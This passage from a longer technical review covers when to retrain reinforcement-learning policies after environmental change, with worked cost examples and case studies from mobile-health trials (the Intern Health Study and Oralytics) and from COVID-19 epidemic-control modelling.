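If retraining costs 10 and waiting through a shift costs 50, retraining is better when the probability of a shift is above 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than the 10 for retraining. At 0.1, the expected cost of waiting is 5, so waiting is better. This assumes that retraining costs 10 whether or not the environment has changed, and that it removes the whole loss from a shift. If it removes only 80 per cent, the threshold rises to 10/40, or 0.25.

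The loss from keeping a stale policy depends on how long it would stay in use. In one of Katz's examples, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than about two days. If the 50 in the first example is a loss of 5 a week for ten weeks, the loss over the last three weeks of a programme is only 15, and the threshold is 10/15, or 0.67.

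The rule needs the probability of a shift, which is not the same as a p-value. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a shift by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. If the prior probability of a shift is 2 per cent, the data must be about 12 times as probable under a shift as without one to justify retraining. If the prior probability is 10 per cent, 2.25 times is enough. Katz recommends a higher prior around events such as product launches and policy changes.

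For reinforcement learning, the rule leaves out several things. A winter that lowers everyone's step count is a shift, but keeping the old policy does no harm, so the relevant probability is that a change has made another policy better. Retraining also doesn't help until there are enough new data. In the prompt example, a policy learned from only two weeks of data after the change would have a 25 per cent chance of prompting everyone, compared with 12 per cent after six weeks. A new policy also affects which data are collected next, because once the app stops sending prompts, nobody can see whether they have started to work again.

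Delay also matters. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) measured its effect in 3,933 runs on streams of labelled examples. Each run had a fixed budget of retrainings, and the old model stayed in use while its replacement trained. When models learned only through full retraining, a fixed schedule beat two kinds of alarm after abrupt and gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. An alarm based on the error rate used most of its retrainings on noise before the change, and a statistical detector missed gradual changes. Alarms did better only when conditions kept alternating. When the models also learned a little from every example, none of the retraining policies made a practical difference.

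A fixed schedule can also fail when retraining takes longer than the scheduled interval. With 20 retrainings over 10,000 steps, one is due every 500 steps. If each takes 520 steps to train and deploy, every second one falls due while the previous one is still under way, so the system skips it and carries out only half of them.

These results come from a simple linear classifier that was given the correct answer immediately after each prediction, a setup that favours prompt correction. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) found more support for adaptive timing. It treats retraining as a series of decisions under delayed labels, and its learned rule beat a fixed schedule that retrained equally often. Neither study involved a policy whose actions shape its own data.

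### Checking the new policy before it takes over

A retrained policy can be worse than the one it replaces, especially after a false alarm or when it was trained on little data. The usual safeguard is to learn the policy from one part of the recent data and evaluate it on the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) proposes switching only if a lower confidence limit on the improvement (the estimated improvement minus a multiple of its standard error) is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method kept its error rate at or below 5 per cent.

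When data are scarce, this protection can reject a better policy. Suppose the designers of the prompt app learn a new policy from half of the users in weeks 17 to 22 and test it on the other half. Stopping the prompts would gain 200 steps, but the test has a standard error of 241, so the 95 per cent lower limit is typically 200 − 1.645 × 241, or about −196, and the new policy fails. Even with all users in the test, it would typically need 12 weeks of data to pass. With four times as many users, three weeks would be enough.

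Such a test keeps the old policy when the evidence is unclear, which makes sense if the old policy is known to be safe. After a change, however, the old policy may be the more dangerous one. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) accounts for this by comparing forecasts of both policies' performance. It replaces the old policy only if the new one is better with high confidence, and otherwise keeps collecting data with the old one. Designers could accept a lower confidence level when delay is harmful, by the same reasoning as Katz's rule.

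Another check is a canary release, in which a small share of users gets the new version first. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) combined it with other safeguards for prediction models in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*. Their system retrains only if a detector has signalled a change, enough labelled data have arrived, and performance has measurably dropped. If there is evidence of a change but the other conditions are not met, it alerts a person and keeps the old model. Every new model goes through a two-stage canary, and the system returns to the old one if the new one does worse. One reason for this caution is that corrupted data, such as readings from a broken sensor, can look like a real change, and a model retrained on them would learn the fault.

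The researchers tested the system on 13 data streams, with mixed results. On streams with a change inserted at a known date, it retrained before that date only an eighth to a third as often as a system that retrained at every alarm. It beat all three simple comparison strategies on only four streams, and only within a limited range of penalties for retraining. When that penalty was no larger than the penalty for a single prediction error, removing the canary improved results on 11 streams. On the stream designed to show the value of returning to an old model, the system did return to one but did worse than methods that simply retrained.

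If the app randomly assigns users in a canary to the old policy, which prompts everyone, or the new one, which prompts no one, the canary also provides the comparison that was missing when all users got the same treatment.

### Acting before an alarm

Detection and retraining always come after the change. Three lines of research try to prepare for it, each under its own conditions.

The first approach estimates how a policy will perform on a future date. An earlier method, Prognosticator, estimates the policy's value in each past period and fits a trend. A straight line through the weekly effects in the prompt example predicts −148 for week 23 and −338 for week 30, although the true effect stays at −200. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) instead uses recurring patterns, such as seasons, weekdays and holidays.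 Its estimator, OPFV, gives weight only to records that share the chosen feature with the target date, and adds a regression to account for other differences between dates.

Suppose an app has two years of records, and prompts add 100 steps in December and 300 in every other month. An ordinary estimate for next December would be the average, 283, while OPFV would give 100. The price is that it uses only a twelfth of the records, so its standard error is about 3.5 times as large. Two conditions apply:

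- The recorded policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new policy might take.
- The feature of the target date must occur in the records.

The remaining bias is the average difference between the real change since the matching dates and the change the regression predicts. If prompts have lost another 50 steps of effect since the last two Decembers and the regression misses this, the estimate is 50 steps too high. No calendar feature could have predicted fatigue that first set in during week 17. OPFV also applies only to contextual bandits, so it does not cover actions that change a user's later state.

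Other researchers forecast the shift itself. FORL, by Ada and colleagues, deals with sensors whose readings are off by an unknown amount that differs from one episode to the next. A general-purpose forecasting model predicts the next error from past ones, and the agent subtracts it from its readings. During the episode, a second model uses the agent's movements to narrow down where it could be. For example, if a robot in a maze moves north three steps and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. FORL combines these possible locations with the forecast. The policy never changes. In experiments that added real time series to standard benchmarks, FORL consistently did better than competing methods.

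To make its forecasts, FORL needs access to the true past errors from time to time, for example when a technician recalibrates a sensor. It also requires the transitions and rewards to stay the same, so it could correct a step counter that adds 2,000 steps to everyone's count this week, but it could not help if users began responding differently to prompts.

The third approach is a policy that adapts without retraining. According to Ni and colleagues, classical offline reinforcement learning treats the learned policy as a final decision rule. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys policies that also take a record of recent actions and rewards, called the context, as input. Their parameters stay fixed, but their decisions change with the context. If the last few prompts were followed by lower step counts, such a policy could stop sending them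 within weeks. It must learn during training to infer current conditions from this kind of history, so its training data need to cover a variety of conditions.

The main weakness Run and Ding identify is stale context. A longer history gives the policy more evidence in a constant environment, but after a change it can keep the policy acting on conditions that have ended. Designers must therefore choose between old and new data again, this time for the context. An old record may become useful again if its regime returns. They argue that average reward and performance on new tasks are not enough to show that a policy adapts. They recommend changing the environment during a test and measuring how quickly the policy recovers, how much outdated records mislead it, and whether it can reuse old ones.

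The context also covers only the actions the policy has taken, so the designers of the prompt app would still have to randomize some prompts.

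## Mobile health and the Intern Health Study

Researchers in mobile health often randomize prompts. In a micro-randomized trial, at every decision time a computer randomly decides whether to prompt each participant, so the records show how people behave with and without a prompt throughout the trial. Li and colleagues tried their Q-function test on one of these trials, the 2018 Intern Health Study, and learned new policies from the data collected after the changes it detected. In some other trials, a learning algorithm chooses the prompts, so the research teams have to monitor and update a policy while people are using it.

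### Why prompts stop working

People may habituate to prompts, responding less as the messages become familiar, or come to find them a burden. Li and colleagues expect that either reaction could turn the effect of an activity suggestion from positive to negative, and that a policy that ignores this could drive people to delete the app. They cite the first HeartSteps trial, a walking study that Klasnja and colleagues published in 2019. Hu and colleagues add that differences in medical interns' shift schedules and workloads may also affect how well prompts work.

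The burden of prompts can be hard to see in the records, because people who leave a study stop sending data. Suppose a prompt at first adds 300 steps a day for everyone. Later, half of the users delete the app, while the others still gain 300. The measured effect stays at 300, although the average effect across the original group has fallen to 150.

According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, the first HeartSteps trial lasted 42 days and included 37 adults. The app randomized whether to deliver an activity suggestion up to five times a day, for up to 210 decisions per person. The paper's analysis excludes the ten adults who never interacted with the app. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, advise against removing such people, because the next group of users will also include some who disengage, and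 they may be the ones who most need better-timed prompts.

*A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)*, a pilot study of an activity app, compared heart rate 30 minutes after the intervention with a baseline. The increase was significant in the second week (p = 0.03) but not in the first (p = 0.13) or third (p = 0.47). The loss of significance in the third week is consistent with habituation, but the weak response in the first is not. With about 17 participants in each comparison, the whole pattern could be due to chance.

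### The 2018 trial

In the United States, doctors in their first year of residency are called interns, and their work is so stressful that their rates of depression are several times those of the general population. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that tested when phone messages help them. The 1,565 interns in the trial, from 42 specialties, wore Fitbits that recorded their steps and sleep, and rated their mood in an app every day.

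Every week for 26 weeks, the system randomly assigned each intern to receive messages about one topic (mood, activity, or sleep) or no messages. In a week with messages, the app sent one each day with a probability of one half, or 3.5 a week on average. To prevent fatigue, the researchers alternated tips with summaries of the intern's own data. They also repeated no message until the supply ran out, so an intern typically went 16 weeks without seeing the same one twice.

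Li and colleagues treated this as a reinforcement-learning problem with one decision a week, whether to send activity messages. The trial had sent them with a probability of 1 in 4, so "not sending" includes weeks with mood messages, sleep messages or no messages. The reward was the week's average daily step count. The state contained the step counts of the previous two weeks and the previous week's sleep and mood.

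### What the trial found about change over time

NeCamp and colleagues found that activity messages raised step counts a little on average, and that the effect depended on how much an intern already walked. A week of activity messages added an estimated 165 steps a day for interns who had averaged 5,625 steps a day in the previous week, but subtracted an estimated 60 for those who had averaged 12,100. The estimated effect changed sign at 10,614 steps, although this pattern depended partly on how the researchers filled in missing data. They found no strong evidence that the messages' effects changed during the 26 weeks.

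This seems to conflict with the change points that Li and colleagues report, but both results could be right. NeCamp and colleagues pooled the specialties, so an effect that rose in one and fell in another could cancel out. Li and colleagues tested each specialty separately. Their test can also reject stationarity when everyone simply walks less, and the trial ran from June 30 to December 28, as the days grew shorter and colder.

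Every intern also started on the same date, so habituation and seasonal effects are confounded in the records. Interns would typically have received their first repeated messages around week 17, in late October. However, interns in every specialty received messages from the same pool, and Li and colleagues detected a change in only some specialties.

Work schedules are another possible cause. NeCamp and colleagues did not measure them reliably and planned to collect them in the next year's trial. The effect of a 3 p.m. message may change when an intern moves from daytime clinics to night shifts, and if the state omits schedules, this would look like a change in the environment.

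### Change points in three specialties

Li and colleagues learned policies from the first 22 weeks and evaluated them on the last four. They analysed interns in emergency medicine (141), pediatrics (211) and family practice (125), who together made up about 30 per cent of the trial's participants. They expected interns in the same specialty to be more likely to share a change point. Their backward scan tested windows reaching back 5 to 18 weeks from week 22, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95.

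In emergency medicine, the p-values fell fairly steadily as the windows grew longer, and the scan kept weeks 16 to 22. The p-values rose again in the longest few windows, which Li and colleagues attribute to a small effective sample at the edge of the record. Since longer windows contain more data, the rise might also reflect an earlier change that the later one partly reversed.

In pediatrics, the scan kept weeks 17 to 22. This was the shortest window it tried, so the latest change might have come after week 17. The p-values formed a U shape.

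In family practice, most p-values were close to 1, and the scan kept the whole record. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because the rule that combines p-values from several runs raises insignificant ones, and because family practice had the fewest interns, which made a change harder to detect.

Li and colleagues learned one policy from the weeks the scan kept and another from all 22 weeks. They estimated the value of both on weeks 23 to 26 with fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation. It works like fitted Q-iteration, except that each target uses the value of the action the policy would take in the next state instead of the highest value. The table gives the results in steps a day. The last column is the estimated value of the trial's own random sending, and the differences were calculated before rounding.

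| Specialty | Discount factor | Weeks since the latest detected change | All 22 weeks | Difference | Random sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.9 | 8,237 | 8,108 | +129 | 7,824 |
| Emergency | 0.95 | 8,296 | 8,128 | +168 | 7,777 |
| Pediatrics | 0.9 | 7,883 | 7,925 | −42 | 7,731 |
| Pediatrics | 0.95 | 7,849 | 7,960 | −112 | 7,721 |
| Family practice | 0.9 | 8,063 | 8,063 | 0 | 7,968 |
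| Family practice | 0.95 | 7,984 | 7,984 | 0 | 7,957 |

### Why ignoring the change did better in pediatrics

Li and colleagues attribute the pediatrics result to two changes close together, the second of which roughly undid the first, as in the exam-period example. In that case, the policy learned from all 22 weeks had nearly four times as much data, and only a small part of it came from different conditions.

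If this explanation is right, habituation is an unlikely cause. Interns who had tired of the messages would not normally recover while the messages kept coming, but a temporary change in workload could begin and end within a few weeks.

Li and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the result, however, and the data provide no separate test of it. A direct test would be to learn a policy only from the weeks before the first change and after the second. If the explanation is right, that policy should do at least as well as the one learned from all 22 weeks.

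### How reliable the gains are

The estimated gain in emergency medicine was between 1.6 and 2.1 per cent. No intern received messages under either policy, so both policies' values were estimated from the records of interns who received messages at random. These values also include outcomes far beyond the evaluation period. The first four weeks carry only 34 per cent of the weight in a policy's long-run value with a discount factor of 0.9, and 19 per cent with 0.95. For later weeks, the method assumes that the conditions of weeks 23 to 26 last forever.

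Li and colleagues assume that nothing changed during those four weeks, December 1 to December 28. Holidays and winter weather could easily have altered how much interns walked and how they responded to messages. If so, the comparison may show which policy suits December rather than which suits the period after the detected change.

The gains are also small compared with the likely noise. Li and colleagues average the values over ten splits of the data and give no standard errors, but a rough estimate is possible. The last four weeks contain 564 intern-weeks in emergency medicine, about 141 of them with activity messages. In the whole trial, weekly step averages had a standard deviation of 3,285. Even if the state explained half of that variation, the estimated effect of a week of activity messages would have a standard error of about 230 steps a day. Two policies that disagreed about every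 intern would differ in value by about the size of that effect, so a difference of 129 or 168 could be chance. For pediatrics, the standard error is about 185 by the same calculation, so the loss there could also be chance.

The estimated gains over random sending in emergency medicine, 413 and 519 steps a day, look too large for messages this weak. Under the relationship that NeCamp and colleagues fitted, a week of activity messages adds about 210 steps a day for the interns who benefit most. Sending them every week instead of one week in four would therefore add at most about 160. If half of each week's gain carried over to the next week, the long-run gain would double to about 320, still less than 413. Emergency interns may respond more strongly than others, but error in the evaluation is at least as likely an explanation.

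Two technical faults in the trial add to the uncertainty. On 8 of the 182 days, server problems stopped all messages. If the records for those days still show a week of activity messages, the fault could look like habituation in a test for change. The weekly randomization also ran without replacement, although the researchers had intended to sample with replacement. If the system used all four options before repeating one, an intern who had received activity messages last week had on average a 1 in 16 chance of receiving them again, instead of 1 in 4. Weeks without activity messages would then follow weeks with them too often, and any effect that lasted into the next week would bias the comparison. Including last week's steps in the state probably removes part of this bias.

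Missing data are a further problem, especially late in a study, when complete data matter most for detecting the latest change. *Effectiveness of gamified team competition as mHealth intervention for medical interns* describes a later trial with 1,779 interns. Its researchers collected 26 weeks of data but analysed only the first 12, because the share of missing data had increased notably as the study went on. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used data from HeartSteps II, a year-long micro-randomized trial, and selected ten participants, partly because each had less than 40 per cent missing data. To reduce the burden on participants, the trial's protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, partly combined the surveys with the prompts.

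Other researchers have built on the Intern Health Study. Hu and colleagues simulated interns in three groups with one, two and no change points, the pattern Li and colleagues had found. Their method did badly when the messages had weak effects, and the effects in the real trial were also small. Wang and colleagues report that their doubly robust test had advantages in finding change points and raising long-term rewards in a real mobile health example.

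### Updating a policy during a trial

The policies in the Intern Health Study analysis were never deployed, but a learning algorithm did control the prompts in a trial of Oralytics, a system that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. Each took part for 70 days, and twice a day the algorithm determined whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time.

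According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the designers' prior data came from a study of 32 users in which the app sent no messages, so it didn't show how people respond to a prompt. The algorithm therefore had to learn this during the trial. Every Sunday morning, it used all participants' data so far to update its estimate of how much a prompt improves brushing. It then sent prompts with a higher probability in situations where they seemed more likely to help.

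Oralytics accounts for habituation in its state and reward. The state includes how often the person received prompts in the past week, how well they brushed, and whether they opened the app the day before. The reward is brushing quality minus a penalty for prompting someone who has recently received many prompts. The penalty can be higher if they have also been brushing well. The algorithm can therefore learn that a prompt works less well after a week with many prompts, even if the environment has not changed.

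However, neither the state nor the model includes the date, and the weekly update weights old and new records equally. After a change, weekly updates would therefore correct the policy only slowly, as in the prompt example.

Two features of the trial would make a change easier to detect. The algorithm kept the probability of sending a prompt within a fixed range, away from 0 and 1, so the data always included both actions. Also, about five participants joined every two weeks, so an analyst could separate habituation from seasonal change, which was not possible in the Intern Health Study.

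After the trial, Trella and colleagues asked whether the algorithm had really learned. In the mornings, for people who brushed poorly and had not opened the app, the estimated benefit of a prompt rose over the course of the trial. To check whether this could be chance, they reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulated trial where prompts had no effect in that situation, and the simulated runs showed much the same pattern. In the evenings, for people who brushed poorly and had received few prompts, the estimated benefit rose more than in the simulations, so the learning appeared to be real. Because estimates can drift even in a constant environment, looking for habituation in an algorithm's changing estimates requires a similar check.

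### What the trial's monitoring could detect

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe how Oralytics checked itself while it ran. The team sorted possible problems into three levels:

- Red problems endanger participants or the scientific value of the data. Examples are an unreasonable number of prompts and a failure to save records.
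- Yellow problems keep the algorithm from learning or personalizing, such as missing sensor data.
- Green problems need documentation so that analysts can allow for them later.

Red and yellow problems trigger an immediate email to the engineers. One yellow alert came when, as more participants joined, the system exceeded its limit on data requests per minute and received empty replies. On another occasion, clinical staff noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. A component had timed out before the algorithm replied and sent some phones a blank schedule. The engineers fixed the fault on the next business day and recorded who had missed prompts and when.

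The system also had fallback methods, planned in advance to take over when something failed. Each morning, it prepared a schedule for the next 70 days instead of a single decision, so a phone that lost contact could continue with its last schedule. The table summarizes the faults that Trella and colleagues list for the trial.

| Fault | Days | Participants affected per day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
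| The algorithm's server went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | Use the last schedule sent to the phone |
| The system could not read its database | 3 | 1 to 5 | Decide on prompts by coin toss |
| Data on app use did not arrive | 8 | 1 | Store the record but leave it out of the weekly update |

Despite the monitoring, an engineering fault spoiled the records of 7 of the 79 participants. None of the checks described tests for a change in how participants respond to prompts. A participant could stop responding to prompts altogether without triggering an alert, as long as the number of prompts stayed within its limits and the data arrived. Software monitoring still matters for detecting a stale policy, because without a record of the blank schedules, the missing prompts would look like prompts that had stopped working.

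### Why researchers wait until the next trial

An analyst who detects a change during a trial might not be free to act on it. Trella and colleagues explain that trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their design in advance, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment. If researchers change the algorithm midway, other scientists cannot tell exactly what participants received or repeat the study. The registered design includes weekly updates, so those are acceptable, but it would not include an unplanned restart after an alarm. In principle, a team could also register a rule for detecting change and retraining.

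Small samples also limit what an algorithm can do. With only 140 decisions per person, the Oralytics team chose to learn one policy for everyone. When they simulated the trial again using its own data, the shared policy gave an average brushing score of 69.7, about half a per cent higher than the 69.4 from separate policies for each person. Restarting after an alarm would have left the algorithm with even less data.

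Gazi and colleagues recommend making design decisions between trials. They build a simulation of the target group from earlier data, test candidate algorithms in it, use the best one in the next trial, and update the simulation with the new data. They call differences between the old data and the next trial "data-deployment mismatches". These can arise from changes in the population, in how people use technology, or in the time of year, since an activity study run in winter is a poor guide to summer. When they cannot answer a question from the old data, they vary the simulation's assumptions, for example by making the effect of a prompt stronger or weaker, and look for an algorithm that does well in every variant.

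The HeartSteps project shows how large these differences can be. Its first version ran in Michigan with Jawbone wristbands and gave prompts at random. The second used a learning algorithm for people with hypertension in Seattle, with Fitbit watches because the Jawbone was no longer available. If responses to prompts differed between the two, it would be impossible to tell whether the cause was time, the people, the place or the device. The second version also included a measure of app use in its state, which the first version lacked.

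The third version, which was still in development when Gazi and colleagues wrote, also changes the goal. The second version's algorithm tried to increase steps in the 30 minutes after each decision. Newer research suggests that how people feel about exercise better predicts whether they keep it up, so the new algorithm will try to improve those feelings instead. No earlier version measured them, so the team has to infer them from how much people walked with and without prompts. Records from the first two versions can still help predict walking, but a Q-function learned from them would be out of date even if the users had not changed, because it estimates the old reward.

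## Epidemic control

Researchers could randomize prompts in the Intern Health Study because one intern's messages had little effect on the others. In an epidemic, people infect one another, and a government usually sets the same restrictions for a whole region and sees events unfold only once. COVID-19 nevertheless led many researchers to treat the choice of restrictions as a reinforcement-learning problem. Almost all of them trained and evaluated their policies in simulators.

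### Restrictions as actions

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, simulated a town of 1,000 people who go to work, school and shops and infect one another there. The government is the agent. It observes test results and hospital numbers, which understate the epidemic and lag behind it. Its action is to raise, lower or keep a restriction stage between 0 (none) and 4 (the strictest). Apart from a small penalty for changing stages, the daily reward is

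−0.4 × (excess of critical patients over hospital capacity, as a share of capacity) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5

With a capacity of 10, the penalty is 0.2 for 15 critical patients and 0.1 for a day at stage 4. Kompella and colleagues trained the policy for about a million steps in episodes of 120 days and evaluated it in 30 simulated runs. The policy did better on every measure than their best hand-written rule, which imposed stage 4 for 30 days and then reopened one stage every ten days. They assumed no vaccine was coming and survival rates stayed constant, and they did not try the policy in a real community.

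Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, used records from six Chinese cities between January and May 2020, with three levels of restriction and two costs, new infections and lost economic output. Every week their method re-estimates an epidemic model from all six cities' data and searches for the best policy for each of several trade-offs between the costs. Policymakers see the predicted results and choose a policy. In simulations that began on day 12 of the record, the method generally did better than fixed rules, such as a lockdown whenever daily cases pass a threshold. The simulated virus spread at a constant rate under each level of restriction.

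Later studies made the simulated epidemics more detailed. In *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) modelled England's epidemic with 14 population groups, including vaccinated people whose protection wanes. Every ten days for 300 days from August 2020, their program re-estimated infection rates from the number of patients in intensive care and chose among four levels of restriction. It used one of two planners. One searched for the intensive-care occupancy thresholds at which to tighten restrictions, and the other ran Q-learning on simulated futures. With a low weight on economic costs, both led to fewer patients in intensive care and a higher total reward than the government's actual decisions. The outcomes came from the same epidemic model that the planners used, fitted to the whole record,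 so the comparison cannot reveal errors in that model.

Iannucci and colleagues also tried model-free Q-learning. The controller made one update every ten days, or 30 in total, to a table of 800 values (200 occupancy groups and 4 actions). It reacted late and weakly, and intensive care occupancy peaked higher than it actually did in England.

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) used records from 176 countries to build a simulator that they could adapt to different diseases. In it, a 5 per cent drop in measles vaccination coverage required much stricter and costlier measures. Simulated COVID-19 infection totals differed from recorded totals by 29 per cent for the United Kingdom and 91 per cent for the United States. The simulator also treats immunity as permanent, which Chen and Zilka consider valid only for the six or seven weeks that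 their episodes last.

*Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026), a review of 19 studies, describes an exception to the reliance on simulators. In 2020, a system called Eva allocated scarce COVID-19 tests among travellers at 40 entry points on the Greek border. It treated each type of traveller as one option in a bandit problem, giving most tests to types with many infections and some to types with few results so far. Deciding whom to test is much less dangerous than deciding whether to close schools.

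### How a good rule goes stale

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Suppose R is 2.5 without restrictions. A rule that cuts contacts by 60 per cent brings it to 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, which holds cases steady. If a variant then raises the unrestricted R to 5, the same rule leaves R at 2.0, and cases double with each generation of infections. Contacts would then have to fall by 80 per cent to hold cases steady.

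Other changes can make the rule too weak or too strict:

| Situation | R without restrictions | R under the old rule | Cut to order for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original virus | 2.5 | 1.0 | 60% |
| A variant spreads twice as fast | 5 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Vaccination makes half the population immune | 1.25 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Immunity wanes to 30 per cent of the population | 1.75 | 0.7 | 43% |
| People make only two thirds of the cut ordered | 2.5 | 1.5 | 90% |

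After vaccination, the old rule controls infections but cuts contacts three times as much as necessary. A policymaker who watched only case numbers would see them falling and might never learn that the rule had become too strict.

A rule that responds to hospital numbers also becomes outdated. Suppose patients reach intensive care three generations after infection. With a variant that doubles R, infections grow by an extra factor of 2³ = 8 during that lag, so when the rule reaches its threshold, there are eight times as many current infections as its designers expected. Changes in testing can have a similar effect. If testing detects half as many of the infections, a threshold of 100 reported cases represents twice as many actual infections.

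The state can include some of these changes. Iannucci and colleagues include vaccination and waning immunity in their epidemic model, so both can vary without changing its transition function. R also falls during an epidemic as fewer people remain susceptible, without any change in the transition function. A new variant changes that function unless the state records which variant is circulating.

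The cause of a change can stay unclear long afterward. *Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying parameters in stochastic models* (Cazelles, Champagne and Dureau, 2018) describes an unexpected third wave of H1N1 influenza in the United Kingdom in the winter of 2010–11, although few people were still susceptible. In a model, a large rise in transmissibility explained the wave. That rise could have come from evolution of the virus, the very cold weather or both.

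### Why regular re-estimation can lag

Weekly re-estimation, as in the method of Wan and colleagues, can be slow to reflect a new variant. Apart from prior assumptions, the method estimates the infection rate under each level of restriction by dividing all infections recorded under that level by the total exposure, giving old data the same weight as new. Suppose a region spends ten generations under the 60 per cent cut, with 1,000 new infections in each, before the variant takes over and doubles R. The data from those ten generations would still count in full, so the estimated rate for that level would at first be too low.

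| Generations since the variant took over | Infections in the latest generation | Estimated R | True R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.09 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 1.76 | 2.0 |

The estimate catches up mainly because the outbreak grows until its data outweigh the old records. After three generations, a planner that scaled its restrictions to the estimate would cut contacts by 72 per cent, but infections would still grow by about 40 per cent per generation.

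Having a separate rate for each level causes another problem. The rate for the strictest level changes only when the government uses that level, so until then the planner predicts that a lockdown will work as well as it did against the old virus. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that transmission and the effects of restrictions change over time, yet their model also has one constant rate per level for a period in which two more transmissible variants, Alpha and Delta, spread through England.

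### Change points in Germany's first wave

In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model to Germany's reported cases up to 21 April 2020. The model allows up to three changes in the spreading rate, which is the number of people an infectious person infects per day when nearly everyone is susceptible. Subtracting the rate at which people stop being infectious, about 0.13 a day, gives the daily growth rate of active infections.

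| Estimated date | Measure at about that time | Spreading rate | Daily growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Cancellation of large events | 0.43 to 0.25 | 12% |
| 16 March | Closure of schools and many shops | 0.25 to 0.15 | 2% |
| 24 March | Ban on most contacts | 0.15 to 0.09 | −3% |

They concluded that only the third measure turned growth into decline. The estimated change points match the dates of the measures partly because they centred the prior distributions for those points on 9, 16 and 23 March. Wider priors gave consistent results, but three change points fitted the data better than two by less than one standard error.

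Each change took about two weeks to show in the reported cases, because the median reporting delay was 11.4 days and the change needed about three more days to take full effect. Dehning and colleagues warned that a government lifting restrictions would be "effectively blind" to renewed growth for that long. In the variant example, with five days per generation, infections would grow sevenfold in two weeks.

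Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models*, examined the same wave and reached a different conclusion. They estimated when each patient fell ill, including the 28 per cent with no recorded date, and used the incubation period to work back to the time of infection. They estimated the change points from the data, without priors centred on the dates of the control measures. New infections grew by 32 per cent a day until 5 March and by about 10 per cent a day until 10 March. They then fell by about 2 per cent a day, and by 6 per cent a day from 27 March. The main change came between 9 and 13 March, more than a week before the contact ban.

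Küchenhoff and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the data. The delay between a person falling ill and appearing in the records changed during the wave, which distorts a curve of reported cases. Dehning and colleagues had assumed this delay was constant.

The analyses also measure different things. New infections per day are roughly the spreading rate multiplied by the number of infectious people. A sudden fall in the rate from 0.25 to 0.15 cuts new infections by 40 per cent at once, even if the number of infectious people still grows by 2 per cent a day. New infections would then take about 25 days to return to their earlier level, so a peak does not prove that the measures were enough to stop the epidemic from growing. Küchenhoff and colleagues report that Dehning's team made a similar argument in a later addendum.

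Küchenhoff and colleagues also cite an estimate that the share of infections detected halved between 2 March and 12 April. That would lower the counts by about 1.5 per cent a day in mid-March, which is most of the 2 per cent decline they found. This effect is too small to explain the earlier drop from 32 per cent growth.

The dates of illness make the earlier peak more credible, but they do not show whether infections would have kept falling without the contact ban. A planner would conclude from the first analysis that only the strictest level stops growth, and from the second that milder measures and voluntary caution can be enough.

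### Transmission rates that drift

Change points suit measures that begin on a set day. Cazelles and colleagues handle gradual change by letting the transmission rate follow a random walk, moving up or down by small random amounts. They use case counts to estimate its path and how fast it tends to move. *A mechanistic and data-driven reconstruction of the time-varying reproduction number*, by Cazelles, Champagne and colleagues (2021), applies this approach to COVID-19. *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters for forecasting COVID-19 cases* also uses random walks, because a model with fixed parameters could not reproduce the several peaks in the data. Its developers set the step size by trial and error.

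In dengue records from Phnom Penh for 2002 to 2013, Cazelles and colleagues (2018) found that the transmission rate peaked one to two months before cases did, and they suggest using this lead in a warning system. But their estimate for a given month also uses later case counts, so an estimate made at the time would be less certain. Temperature tracked the seasonal pattern of transmission, but the relation between climate and dengue changed over time, and a model that derived the transmission rate from temperature described the epidemic well only over short periods.

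A flexible transmission rate also reflects the effects of anything the model omits. Cazelles and colleagues note that case counts alone can hardly distinguish a change in transmission from a change in how much people avoid one another. They also had to use prior information to separate the reporting rate from the initial number of infections. A planner needs these distinctions because a more transmissible virus and a less cautious public may call for different actions.

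### Why the tests are hard to use here
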